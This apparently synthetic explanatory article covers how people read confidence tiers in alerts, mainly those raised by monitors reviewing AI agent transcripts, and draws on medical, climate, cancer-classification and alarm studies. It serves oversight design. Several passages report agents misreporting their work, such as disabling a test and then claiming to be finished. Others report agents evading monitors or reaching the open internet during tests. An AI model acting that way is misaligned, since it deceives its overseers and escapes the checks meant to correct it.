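# Confidence tiers in AI flags: how people read "confirmed", "possible" and "suspected", and how to write alerts they read correctly

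## How a detector's score becomes a word that someone acts on

A confidence tier is one of a small set of ordered grades, such as "possible", "likely" and "confirmed", that a detector attaches to what it finds. Weather services grade their warnings this way, radiologists grade their findings, and programs that monitor AI systems have begun to do the same. Grades replace a plain yes or no mostly because detectors' results are often uncertain, and a person with two hundred alerts to review in an afternoon needs to know which to open first.

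An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running code or sending messages as it goes. Agents produce far more activity than people can read, so companies use a second AI model, called a monitor, to read it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how monitors flag suspicious activity in transcripts of what agents did, and how human reviewers then judge whether it is concerning and choose a response. All of this happens after the agent has acted. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that a flag can also trigger an automatic safeguard with no person involved.

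Few flags reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those flags, or one in two thousand. The method used to rank flags therefore matters about as much as the method used to raise them.

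The agent's session leads to the reviewer's decision in five steps. The monitor scores the session, a threshold sorts the score into a tier, a label names the tier, the reviewer forms a belief from the label, and the reviewer acts on that belief. Each step can fail even if the other four work as intended.

### One flag, five steps

Suppose a coding agent reasons that it should not disable a test, disables it anyway, and then reports that the work is finished. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, describes behaviour much like this. A monitor reads the transcript and returns a number. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) has monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and averages several ratings. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) also uses a scale from 1 to 10, but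 to rate how severe the behaviour is.

A 7 on either scale does not mean a 70% chance. A score can be read as a probability only after someone has shown that it is calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 sessions scored at 70% turn out to be real cases. A monitor can rank sessions nearly perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, because good ranking only requires that worse sessions score higher.

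Next, somebody picks the thresholds, the scores at which a session moves from one tier to the next. If the lowest threshold is set low, the monitor raises many false alarms, which are flags on sessions where nothing was wrong. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses, which are real problems that get no flag. As long as the scores of harmless and harmful sessions overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. The number of available reviewers often determines the choice. Pramod and colleagues build this constraint into their method by setting a limit on false alarms and looking for the monitor that catches the most problems within it.

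*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulates a system that warns hospital staff when a patient's symptoms are likely to worsen. The researchers set each symptom's threshold so that alarms came before 10% of treatments. For nausea, that threshold was a predicted risk of 22.9%. Nausea worsened in 9.2% of cases overall, which is the base rate, the share of all cases that are real, whether flagged or not. Of the nausea alarms, 28.5% were real, about three times the base rate, but the system caught only 34.5% of the patients whose nausea worsened. The researchers also tried a single threshold of 41% for all nine symptoms. Nausea and anxiety, the two that worsened least often, then produced no alarms, and a nurse could easily have taken that to mean these symptoms were unlikely to worsen.

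Thresholds are also less exact in practice than they look in code. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, about a product that blocks risky actions by coding agents, compares the product's monitors with an ideal monitor that would flag everything above the chosen severity and nothing below it. Even the most capable models fall short of this ideal, partly because the labels used to judge them contain errors and partly because real cases don't divide cleanly by severity. Two nearly identical sessions can land in different tiers.

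Then a word replaces the number. A session just over the threshold and a session at the top of the scale may both be labelled "likely", and the reader cannot tell them apart. Some systems pass on more than a word. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in use at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation it has just had. Claude reports the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

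The reader now has to turn the label back into a belief, and people differ widely in the chance they attach to a word like "likely". A number can also mislead if it measures something other than what the reader wants to know. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, on agents that may give in and leak information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, so its hit rate, the share of real cases it flags, was 82%. Someone who hears "82%" could easily conclude that a flag has an 82% chance of being right, but only 24% of the flagged calls were leaks. A person who receives a flag needs this second figure, the probe's precision, which is the share of flags that prove real and is called positive predictive value in alarm research.

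The last step is the action, which determines how many false alarms are tolerable. In runs where the agent refused to leak, the probe flagged 5.5% of calls. That rate is tolerable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer. But 59% of these runs contained at least one flag, so they would all be halted if a single flag stopped the whole agent. A stricter threshold, meant to stop about 5% of refusing runs, still flagged 29% of them on test data.

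A correct flag can also come too late to use. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* followed critically ill patients on machines that do the work of the kidneys, a treatment during which circulation can become unstable. The alarm went off more than 41 times an hour. A high proportion of alarms were followed by no event, and the rest came so shortly before one that they could hardly guide treatment. The absence of an alarm was more useful, because events seldom followed it. The researchers suggest that it might reassure staff enough to keep removing fluid, though the short warning time limits this use too.

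Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is relaxing when there is none. Compliance should depend on the precision of the alerts, and reliance on how often silence is safe. A reviewer can get one right and the other wrong, for instance by opening every flag but never spot-checking the unflagged sessions, where the misses are. The two habits also affect each other. In laboratory tasks, people who saw more false alarms trusted the silence less, even when it was just as dependable.

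### A monitor and 100,000 sessions

In a simplified example, a monitor reviews 100,000 agent sessions, 100 of which contain a real problem, so the base rate is 0.1%. The monitor sorts its flags into three tiers, with A at the top.

| | Real problem | Nothing wrong | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier A | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Tier B | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| Tier C | 10 | 4,990 | 0.2% |
| No flag | 5 | 94,395 | 0.005% |

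This monitor does well by the usual measures, catching 95 problems out of 100 and raising a false alarm on 5.5% of harmless sessions, but only 1.7% of its 5,600 flags are real. With a binary alarm, which is either silent or alert, every flag would have the same 1.7% chance of being real. The tiers let a reviewer separate the flags that are usually right from a large group that are almost all false alarms. A session in tier C is only twice as likely to be bad as a session picked at random.

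The absence of a flag is also informative. A random session has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a problem, while an unflagged session has a chance of about one in 19,000. People therefore have good reason to rely on the absence of a flag, although it means nobody looks at the five problems the detector missed.

Suppose each review takes ten minutes. Finding one real problem then takes about 17 minutes in tier A, 3 hours and 20 minutes in tier B, and 83 hours in tier C. Whether anyone should review tier C depends on how serious the problems are, which these percentages don't measure.

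### The same label after problems become rarer

Suppose real problems become ten times rarer, perhaps because the developer has fixed the most common fault, while the detector's scoring, thresholds and labels stay the same. Now 10 sessions in 100,000 are bad. Tier A still includes 60% of the bad sessions, which is now six, and about 40 harmless ones, because the number of harmless sessions has barely changed. So 13% of its flags (6 of 46) are real problems. In tier B the share falls to about 0.5%, or two or three real problems among some 478 flags. If tier A is labelled "likely problem", that label was fair at 60% but is now wrong about seven times in eight.

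The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the share of real problems that land in a tier, and *f* for the share of harmless sessions that land there:

precision = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For tier A, *h* is 0.6 and *f* is about 0.0004. When *b* is tiny, reducing it further shrinks the term for real problems proportionally but barely changes the false-alarm term. A better hit rate would help little, since catching all ten of the remaining problems would raise tier A's precision only from 13% to 20%. Returning to 60% would require cutting the false flags from 40 to 4.

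Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reaches the same conclusion about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. Under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits how effective such software can be, and the rate it needs may be too low to attain. The fallacy is judging an alert by the quality of the detector and forgetting how rare the event is. This mistake is easy to make with current monitors. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, but if the 78% and the 1% also held for real problems, the monitor would raise 78 real flags and about 1,000 false ones in the 100,000 sessions with 100 real problems, a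 precision of 7%.

Base rates for misbehaviour by AI agents vary by even more than this in practice. Transluce found severe cases of evading a monitor in around 2% of its coding sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in around 2%. At that base rate, 97% of tier A flags would be real, and about half of tier B flags. At the other extreme, Anthropic searched its records in 2026 for models that had reached the open internet during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) describes the search, in which a first pass flagged 9.2 million of some 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that the company already knew of and nothing else as serious. Even allowing for incidents that ran over several transcripts, the first pass raised something like a million flags for each real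 one. That may be sensible for a filter that passes transcripts to a second reader, but a person told only that a transcript was "flagged" would have learned almost nothing about whether it contained a real incident.

Test sets distort the picture in the opposite direction, since their makers fill them with the thing they want to study. In the main collection of Pramod and colleagues, 582 of 1,165 transcripts are harmful. On such a set, two in three of Tier C's flags would be real, against one in 500 in the running example. The three researchers know this and avoid summary measures that change with the base rate. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, a systematic review of software that looks for harm to hospital patients, reports the same concern in that field. One team in the review proposed replacing precision with the hit rate and the share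 of harmless cases that go unflagged. This works well for comparing two detectors, but someone with one open flag also needs the base rate to judge whether to believe it.

The example of a tenfold drop is also optimistic, because it holds *h* constant. When a developer fixes a common fault or releases a new model, the remaining problems are often of a different sort, and the monitor may catch a smaller share of them. In that case *h* falls along with *b*, and precision drops further than in the example.

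### Two tests of a tier scheme

A tier scheme works if readers' confidence in a flag matches the tier's current precision in the place where they use it. Their response must also suit that precision and the harm a real problem would cause.

Readers can understand a confidence tier correctly and still act on it wrongly. For example, a reviewer may know that 5% of tier B flags are real and close them all unread because 5% sounds small. If a real problem means that an agent has copied customer data to a stranger, finding one is worth an average of twenty short checks. A colleague who thinks half of tier B flags are real overestimates the rate by a factor of ten but rightly opens them all, at least until repeated false flags weaken the habit.

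A flag is worth opening when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss that a check would prevent, exceeds the cost of the check. If a tier B flag has a 5% chance of being real, it is worth opening when catching a real problem saves more than 20 times the cost of a check. After the tenfold drop, catching one must save more than about 190 times that cost, and a reviewer who learned the tiers before the drop cannot see this change from the label.

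## Decide what the tiers measure

A label such as "medium" could describe how likely a flag is to be real, how much harm is at stake, or something else. The designer therefore has to decide what the tiers measure before choosing thresholds or words.

### One ladder, four meanings

The same tier words can stand for four things. Probability is the chance that the flagged problem is real. Evidence status is how far someone has checked the flag, and who checked it. Severity is how bad the problem would be if it were real, and urgency is how soon someone must act for it to help. Severity and urgency often go together, but not always. If an agent leaked a customer file last month, the harm may be severe, but another hour's delay will hardly worsen it. An agent that is deleting test files right now is doing minor damage, but it is urgent to stop it because the damage grows by the minute.

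Numbers can be ambiguous too, since Pramod and colleagues use a 7 to rate suspicion and Apollo Research uses it to rate severity. Similarly, a face-recognition score measures how alike two photographs are, but readers can mistake it for the chance that both photographs show the same person.

The labels "suspected", "possible" and "confirmed" mix probability with evidence status. "Possible" describes a chance, "confirmed" usually means that somebody checked, and "suspected" can mean either. This causes no trouble while reviewers check the highest-scoring flags first and most of those prove real. But a well-calibrated monitor might give an unopened session a 99% chance of containing a real problem, which would put it in the top tier by probability and the bottom tier by evidence status. Or a reviewer might spend an hour on a session and still be unable to tell whether the agent meant to hide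 its mistake. "Possible" fits that session, but it fits an unopened flag just as well, so the next reviewer may repeat the hour's work. There is also no label for a flag that a reviewer has checked and found harmless.

### Tiers defined by evidence

Health authorities avoid this mixture with case definitions, which tie each word to the evidence it requires so that hospitals and health departments in different places count the same thing. *Monkeypox Case Definitions*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sets out three tiers for mpox, the viral disease that CDC still calls monkeypox. The mpox virus belongs to a group of related viruses called orthopoxviruses.

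| Tier | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Suspect | A new characteristic rash, or high clinical suspicion in a patient who meets one of the exposure criteria |
| Probable | No suspicion of another recent orthopoxvirus exposure, such as a vaccination, and one of three laboratory findings: orthopoxvirus DNA in a patient's sample; orthopoxvirus under immunohistochemical testing or electron microscopy; or detectable IgM antibodies to orthopoxviruses 4 to 56 days after the rash began |
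| Confirmed | DNA of the mpox virus itself in a patient's sample, by PCR or next-generation sequencing, or the virus grown in culture from a sample |

A patient meets an exposure criterion if, in the 21 days around the start of the illness, they had contact with someone who had a similar rash or a probable or confirmed diagnosis; had close or intimate contact within a social network where mpox is spreading; traveled to a country with confirmed cases or where the virus is endemic; or had contact with certain African animals or products made from them. CDC also allows a case to be dropped from every tier if another diagnosis fully explains the illness, no rash appears within five days, or good samples show neither virus nor antibodies. The "suspected, possible, confirmed" scale has no similar rules for dropping a case.

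These definitions are based on evidence and contain no percentages. A case is "probable" if a laboratory finds the group of viruses that includes the mpox virus, and "confirmed" if it finds that particular virus. Two doctors with the same test results should therefore choose the same tier, and the tier stays correct when the disease becomes rarer. But the chance that a case in that tier is really mpox can change. A characteristic rash is enough for a suspect case, and doctors sometimes confuse the mpox rash with syphilis, herpes or chickenpox, so the share of suspect cases that are really mpox depends on how common mpox is.

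A case can also have a low evidence status when it is very likely to be real. In 2025 Namibia notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of its first three cases of one strain of mpox. WHO reported the first patient, who had a link to travel, as "probable" and two of his household contacts as "confirmed". With two infections in his household, he very likely had the disease too. He presumably stayed in the lower tier because no laboratory had confirmed the virus in a sample from him.

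Authorities define these words differently. *Mpox*, from British Columbia's disease control centre (BCCDC), classifies a patient with an unexplained rash and a link to a known case or a place of likely transmission as a "probable" case, even without a laboratory result. CDC would call the same patient a suspect case. A company that receives alerts from two vendors can expect them to differ over "probable" in the same way, and only their written definitions will show what each one means.

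Clade I is one of the two main branches of the mpox virus. Under CDC's interim definitions dated December 2025, a patient with confirmed mpox who has recently been somewhere with clade I transmission is a "suspect" clade I case until tests identify the branch. The same patient can be both confirmed and suspect because the tiers apply to two separate claims. The claims about the coding agent that disabled a test and reported its work as finished also need separate tiers. A reviewer may be able to confirm from the log that the agent disabled the test, but only suspect that it meant to deceive anyone. A single "confirmed" on the whole session would mark both claims as confirmed.

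### Keeping evidence, chance and severity apart

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has to express both how good its evidence is and how probable an outcome is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides a separate scale for each.

The first scale is confidence. The scientists writing a chapter rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding on five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The guidance doesn't assign a percentage to any level, and it warns that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". The scientists should also describe in writing the evidence behind each judgement, so that readers can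 trace how they reached it.

The second scale, likelihood, consists of words with numerical ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The same distinction matters for monitors, because one may return 50% after reading a full transcript in which the evidence points both ways, while another may return 50% because half the transcript is missing. A reviewer needs to make a decision on the first flag, but needs to get the rest of the transcript for the second.

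In general, authors should state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then omit the confidence level. When the evidence is weaker, they give only the confidence level, or only the ratings for evidence and agreement. This keeps sentences short and prevents authors from basing a precise-looking probability on poor evidence.

The drawback is that even expert users find the vocabulary hard. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC special reports, recounts criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. The IPCC nevertheless kept the 2010 approach for its Sixth Assessment Report. If scientists with years to write a report struggle to distinguish "high confidence" from "very likely", a reviewer with ten minutes per flag will probably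 struggle too. Readers also have trouble with the likelihood terms themselves.

Security software more often separates confidence from severity. Secureworks' *Detection Severity and Confidence* describes a product that scores each detection on both. The severity score, from 0.01 to 1, measures how large a threat the activity would pose and is divided into five ratings from "informational" to "critical". The confidence score, from 1 to 100, measures the certainty that the activity is malicious.

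However, the two scores don't always give an analyst separate information. One of the product's detectors estimates the probability that an internet domain is a sign of malicious activity and bases both scores on it. An analyst who sees high severity next to high confidence could easily count them as two reasons to worry. Other detectors use scores fixed in advance, such as one pair for each attacker tactic. Their confidence score describes how trustworthy the rule is in general, regardless of the details of the event. That can be a sensible choice, but an analyst needs to know about it.

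### When readers take strength of evidence for size of risk

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, sorts possible causes of cancer into groups that are well known for being misread. Group 1 is "carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A "probably carcinogenic", Group 2B "possibly carcinogenic" and Group 3 "not classifiable". Expert panels choose the group based on studies of people, studies of animals and research on how the substance acts in the body. IARC (2025) reports in its newsletter that a panel put the weedkiller atrazine in Group 2A because there was limited evidence of cancer in people and sufficient evidence in animals. The fungicide vinclozolin went into Group 2B because the evidence was sufficient in animals but inadequate in people.

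IARC's groups show how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. IARC defines a cancer hazard as something that can cause cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. Its panels assess only the hazard. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence that each causes cancer is convincing, although the risk from long-term smoking is much higher. IARC acknowledges that people easily misunderstand the difference between hazard and risk.

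In May 2011 IARC placed the radiofrequency fields that mobile phones emit in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi (2014), in *Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields from cell phones?*, tested how people read the announcement. In April 2012 they invited all 27,000 students of the University of Innsbruck to take an online survey, and 2,013 did. The students read a passage from IARC's press release that gave the classification and reported that one study had found a 40% increased risk of glioma, a brain cancer, among the heaviest users, who spent about 30 minutes a day on the phone over ten years. Most participants misunderstood both the phrase "possibly carcinogenic" and the 40% figure, and they greatly overestimated how large the risk might be.

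One of the 13 questions asked how many additional people would get cancer if the risk rose by 40%. The options were 1 in 4, 4 in 10, 4 in 100, 1 in 40 and a number greater than zero. Most students chose 4 in 10. Only about 10% chose the last option, which the researchers counted as correct because the passage didn't give the normal rate of glioma. That rate is about 4.7 cases per 100,000 adults a year, so a 40% increase would add about 1.9 cases per 100,000, compared with 40,000 per 100,000 if the answer were 4 in 10.

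This is good evidence that the announcement misled its readers, but weaker evidence about the label. Only about one student in 13 responded, and "a number greater than zero" is an odd answer to pick, even for someone who understands percentages. No group read a version with a different label, so it's unclear how much of the overestimate came from "possibly carcinogenic" and how much from "40%". The researchers also disputed IARC's review. *Comments on "Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields"* (2014), a hostile commentary, accuses them of trying to undermine the review, but agrees that most laypeople don't understand either phrase.

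The announcement from IARC (2011) encouraged the confusion. It stated that the panel had not quantified the risk, but it also quoted the panel's chairman, Jonathan Samet, as saying the conclusion meant that "there could be some risk". Clearer framing may not be enough to prevent this. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an experiment in which Freudenstein and colleagues presented short texts about mobile phones as either identifying a hazard or assessing a risk. Most people took the text for a risk assessment in both cases. The report suggests that the hazard version used the word "risk" too often, or that readers treat a hazard as a risk regardless of exposure. People mostly want to know whether their phone is dangerous, and they will use a single grade to answer that question if it is all they have.

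Newspapers in 2011 explained the classification of phones by naming other members of Group 2B. According to Understanding Uncertainty, a website about statistics and risk, phones sounded dangerous when compared with exhaust fumes and DDT but harmless when compared with coffee and talcum powder, all of which were in the group at the time.

In July 2023 IARC classified the sweetener aspartame as a Group 2B hazard, and JECFA, an international committee on food additives, published its assessment of the risk the same day. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) explains that the evidence of cancer in people was limited and that the acceptable daily intake remained 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed it.

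The two answers did not spread equally well. The headline of New Food's *Aspartame "possibly carcinogenic to humans", confirms WHO* (2023) included the grade but not the cans. It also combined "possibly" with "confirms", so a hurried reader could easily think WHO had confirmed a danger rather than just a classification. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in food safety on social media*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,863 posts about aspartame on the Chinese platform Weibo. Posts that mainly described the uncertainty in technical terms, such as probabilities and acceptable limits, drew fewer likes and reposts unless they also included a personal story or a recommended action. Likes don't measure understanding, but they affect which parts of a message people see.

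Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the uncertainties*, surveyed 1,520 Swedish adults in April 2024, nine months after the aspartame announcement. In the survey, 45.3% said artificial sweeteners increase the risk of cancer and 17.4% said mobile phones do, although aspartame and radiofrequency fields are both in Group 2B. The question covered all artificial sweeteners and didn't mention IARC's groups, so it doesn't test the label's effect. But if the shared grade affects what people believe, other influences easily outweigh it.

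*Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* (López-Lázaro, 2025) proposes renaming Group 1 "agents that increase cancer risk in humans" and Group 2B "agents that possibly increase cancer risk in humans". Its example is firefighting, which according to IARC "causes mesothelioma", a rare cancer that about 14 in 10,000 firefighters get during their lives, compared with 7 in 10,000 people generally. The new names would be less alarming than "carcinogenic", but they would put "risk" in the name of every group while the groups still graded evidence. A reader would learn nothing more about the difference between tobacco and processed meat. A name such as "limited evidence that it can cause cancer", with the size of the risk on a separate line, would address the confusion more directly, but it would also need testing on readers.

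### One grade or several fields

The argument for a single grade is mainly practical. A queue can have only one order, and a reviewer with two hundred flags can't weigh four fields for each of them. Four fields with three levels each make 81 combinations, too many to write instructions for. If every reviewer combines the fields in their own way, the same flag will be treated differently depending on who opens it. A designer can decide once how to combine them, with more time and better data than a reviewer has.

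The danger lies in how the designer combines likelihood and severity. Suppose a company scores each flag from one to five on both, with each likelihood point covering 20 percentage points. It multiplies the two scores and calls a result between 5 and 9 "medium".

| | Flag 1 | Flag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may have done | Sent the customer database to a stranger | Saved a report in the wrong folder |
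| Chance that it is real | 5% | 90% |
| Loss if real | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Expected loss (chance × loss) | $50,000 | $90 |
| Likelihood points × severity points | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Label | Medium | Medium |

The first flag has more than 500 times the expected loss of the second, but the points don't show this because a severity of five points stands for 10,000 times the loss of one point. If 20 flags of each kind arrive, about one of the grave ones and 18 of the trivial ones will be real. A reviewer who works through all 40 will find that about half of the "medium" flags are real, although that rate is wrong for both kinds, and that nearly all the real ones were trivial. After a few weeks, the reviewer will take "medium" to mean something minor and may skip the flag about the database.

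Multiplying actual estimates of chance and loss puts the two flags in the right order, but the reviewer can't tell from that order what to do with them. The first needs a quick check, since 19 in 20 such flags are false and cutting the agent off every time would be expensive. For the second, moving the file immediately may cost less than investigating. A company that stores chance and severity separately can also calculate a combined grade later, but no one can recover the 5% and the million dollars from "medium". Separate fields are easier to correct too, because when the base rate falls, someone has to revise the probability but not the severity of a leaked database.

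A good compromise is to sort the queue by a combined priority and show its components in each flag. Secureworks does something like this, with a "Threat Score" for priority in addition to severity and confidence, and some weather services grade likelihood and impact separately before issuing a single colour. Neither Secureworks' documentation nor the IPCC's guidance reports a test of whether readers decide better with separate fields, so the case for separate fields rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Readers may also fail to keep likelihood and severity apart, even when the screen shows them separately. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people read a probability word differently depending on how severe the consequences are, and Mastrandrea and colleagues give the same warning.

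The fields a company can fill in depend on what it knows. Evidence status is the easiest, because it only records what has happened, for example "monitor only", "one reviewer has read the transcript" or "two reviewers agree". It should include an entry for flags that someone has checked and rejected. Severity requires a judgement about what the agent could have affected, and urgency requires knowing whether the agent is still running. Probability is the hardest, because it requires a sample of flags from the same setting with known outcomes. Until a new monitor has that record, "likely" would be a guess, so an accurate label is "unreviewed, high monitor score".

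## Decide how many tiers to use and where to divide them

A monitor that scores sessions from 1 to 10 could sort them into anywhere from one to ten tiers. More tiers preserve more of the score's detail, but they also give readers more to learn and more instructions to follow. Psychologists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly by giving students a simulated control panel with alarms that are sometimes wrong.

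### Why one alarm became several

Most alarms are binary. Designers usually set the threshold low, because missing a real emergency seems worse than raising a false alarm. People then get so many false alarms that they respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm as a remedy. Its simplest form keeps the low threshold and adds a higher one, so a weak signal sets off a "warning" and a strong signal sets off an "alarm". Their experiment had only four participants, but others have since tested the idea on larger groups.

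The idea relies on a habit called probability matching. Clark and Bustamante (2008) explain in *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* that people tend to answer alarms about as often as the alarms are right. If 80% of alarms are real, people answer about 80% of them. With a binary alarm, they can't tell which ones to skip, so they skip real and false alarms alike. With a likelihood alarm, they can skip mostly warnings. Clark and Bustamante had 40 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching for engine trouble. The students made more accurate decisions with likelihood alarms, especially when the probability of a malfunction was 10% rather than 90%.

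The second argument is that a false "warning" should reduce people's trust less than a false "alarm". An alarm means that something is wrong, so the system has made a mistake if nothing is. A warning means only that something might be wrong, so people may not count it as a mistake when everything turns out to be fine.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) summarises an experiment that Wiczorek and Manzey published in 2014. One group used a binary alarm system, and 43% of its alarms were real. The other group used a likelihood system, which had the same alert threshold but divided its alerts into alarms, of which 88% were real, and warnings, of which 29% were real. People responded to about 70% of the binary alarms. With the likelihood system, they responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. This was a smaller share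 of alerts overall (47%), but most of the alerts they ignored were false.

The group with the likelihood system also reported more trust in it. That fits the argument about false warnings, but the system gave users both better information and a milder word, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### What a third alert tier adds

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then tested whether adding another tier would help. Their "four-stage" system has three alert tiers, as many as the monitor in the running example, because alarm researchers count silence as a stage.

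Forty-four students played operators in a chemical plant. An automatic system checked the molecular weight of the product in about six containers a minute. After each check, the student had five seconds to decide whether to click "repair", using only the system's message. They had to solve subtraction problems at the same time. Students earned 1.5 points for each correct subtraction and lost 2 points for each wrong decision about a container, whether they had repaired a good one or let a faulty one through.

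Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. All three systems were equally good at detecting faults, and each raised 68 alerts. They differed only in how they divided those alerts:

| System | Message: "The molecular weight is…" | Alerts | Precision | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | "too high" | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two alert tiers | "too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | "potentially too high" | 52 | 29% | 12 |
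| Three alert tiers | "too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | "probably too high" | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | "potentially too high" | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The students made the most wrong decisions with the binary alarm, fewer with two alert tiers and the fewest with three. They improved by making fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses, which they consider the more dangerous error.

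The students also knew exactly what each tier meant, because they had practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every mistake, and the researchers had then told them each tier's true precision. The experiment therefore measures how people use tiers they understand. A reviewer who sees the word "potentially" in a new monitor's first flag has not practised with the monitor's tiers or been told how precise they are.

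The table also gives a rough estimate of where the improvement came from. The students had no way to tell real alerts from false ones within a tier, so the share of their repairs that were correct should roughly match the share of alerts in that tier that were real. On that assumption, they made about 35 errors with the binary alarm, 22 with two tiers and 18 with three, excluding the one fault that raised no alert. Estimated misses also fell, from 13 to about 12 and then 9, but a difference that small is hard to detect with about 15 students per group.

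Someone who only wanted to avoid errors would have done better than the students. Both kinds of error count equally, so that person would repair a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. With the binary alarm, they would ignore every alert and make 29 errors. With two tiers, they would repair only after "too high" and make 17. A third tier would not reduce their errors further, because "probably too high" is right exactly half the time, so repairing those containers leads to as many errors as leaving them alone. The third tier did help the students, because it led them to choose better among the doubtful containers. With two tiers, they had scattered 12 repairs among 52 such containers. With three, they made nearly all of those repairs on "probably too high" containers, half of which were faulty.

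Wiczorek and colleagues raise another possible explanation. The students responded to most alerts in the upper two tiers and almost none in the lowest, so they may have treated the system as a binary alarm with a stricter threshold. If so, a binary alarm with that threshold should work just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this with 60 students and a similar task. They compared the three earlier systems with a strict binary alarm, whose threshold lay between the two lower tiers of the three-tier system. Participants missed the fewest faults with the strict alarm, even though it failed to flag roughly seven of the 30 faulty containers and the others failed to flag only about one. Participants responded to all of its alarms, 69% of which were real. People with the more sensitive systems got more alerts about real faults but ignored many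 of them.

The experiment also showed that many people merge tiers. Ten of the 14 students with three alert tiers ignored nearly all of the lowest-tier alerts, treating them like no alert. About half responded to nearly every middle-tier alert, treating that tier like the top one. Even so, the three-tier system produced better decisions than the sensitive binary alarm, while the two-tier system's advantage was too small to be significant.

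These results favour a strict binary alarm when real problems are common and a miss does no more harm than a needless response, but most AI monitors meet neither condition. In the running example, a strict alarm for tier A alone would be right 60% of the time but would leave 40 of the 100 problems unflagged. If it also covered tier B, it would leave only 15 unflagged, but just 14% of its flags would be real. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek found that people increasingly ignore nearly all alarms once precision drops below about 40%. When problems are rare, a binary alarm precise enough for people to respond to readily will usually miss much of what the monitor could have caught.

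Going beyond three tiers seems to bring little benefit. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, tested alert systems with two, three or four tiers on 48 people. Participants made more correct decisions with three or four tiers than with two, but four were no better than three.

Grading can also hinder people. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* had people search X-ray images of subway passengers' bags with an AI system that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The system gave either a binary verdict ("danger" or "safe") or one of four grades ("danger", "warning", "possible-safe" or "safe"). With the binary verdict, people got better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones as the AI improved. With four grades, their performance improved between 70% and 80% reliability but fell at 90%. The proposed explanation is that hedged advice from an accurate system gives people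 extra work for little benefit.

That may be right, but each level of reliability had only six people, so chance differences between the groups could account for some of the pattern. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common real problems are. Dangerous items appeared in 30% of the bags in the study, but real problems are so rare in the running example that 98% of the monitor's flags are false, even though it judges 94.5% of sessions correctly. A designer who chose a binary alarm because that monitor was "over 90% reliable" would give up tiers where they are most useful.

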